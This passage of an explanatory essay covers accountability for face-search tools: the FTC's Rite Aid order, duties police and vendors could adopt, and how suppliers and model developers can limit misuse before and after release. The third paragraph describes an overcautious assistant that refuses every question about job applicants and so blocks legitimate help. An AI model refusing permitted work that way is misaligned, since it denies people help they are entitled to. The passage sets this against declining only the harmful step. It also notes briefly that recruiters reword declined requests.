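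A police force could adopt most of these duties. Before buying a face-search tool, it could demand test results for the kind of pictures it searches. It could set a minimum picture quality, record every wrong match and tell people when a match led officers to them. Hale would then have learned how police got his name without needing a lawyer. Police could use the order as a model, but it sets no precedent for them, because the FTC regulates businesses and Rite Aid settled before any trial.

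The case also gives vendors a reason to be open about accuracy, because an institution that has to ask about it can reject a vendor that will not answer. Rite Aid's failure to ask does not show that its vendors behaved well, since the FTC did not bring this case against them.

### What a supplier can reasonably refuse to do

The measures above mostly concern a vendor's own product, such as which pictures it accepts, what it returns and whom it keeps as a customer. Vendors are right that they cannot supervise the police and should not have a veto over arrests. But a vendor that learns a force is arresting people on matches alone can report the problem to the force's leaders, and suspend the account if nothing changes, without deciding whether any particular suspect is guilty.

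Restrictions can also block good uses. A strict threshold may exclude the real thief, and an assistant that refuses every question about job applicants cannot help a small employer write fair interview questions. Developers can block fewer good uses by restricting only the step that causes the harm. The assistant could help with the questions and explain the law, but decline to rank fifty named people for rejection. It will still sometimes misjudge a request, and a determined recruiter will reword a request that it declines.

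How much a supplier should do also depends on how much control it keeps. A company that runs a face-search service can quickly change the match threshold for every customer. A developer that publishes a model for anyone to download cannot see the searches, correct old copies or cut off a police force. It has to take most of its precautions before release, when it can still test for likely misuse, publish what it finds and decide whether to release the model. After release, the vendor or institution that runs the model has to set the thresholds, keep the logs and stop using it if it fails.
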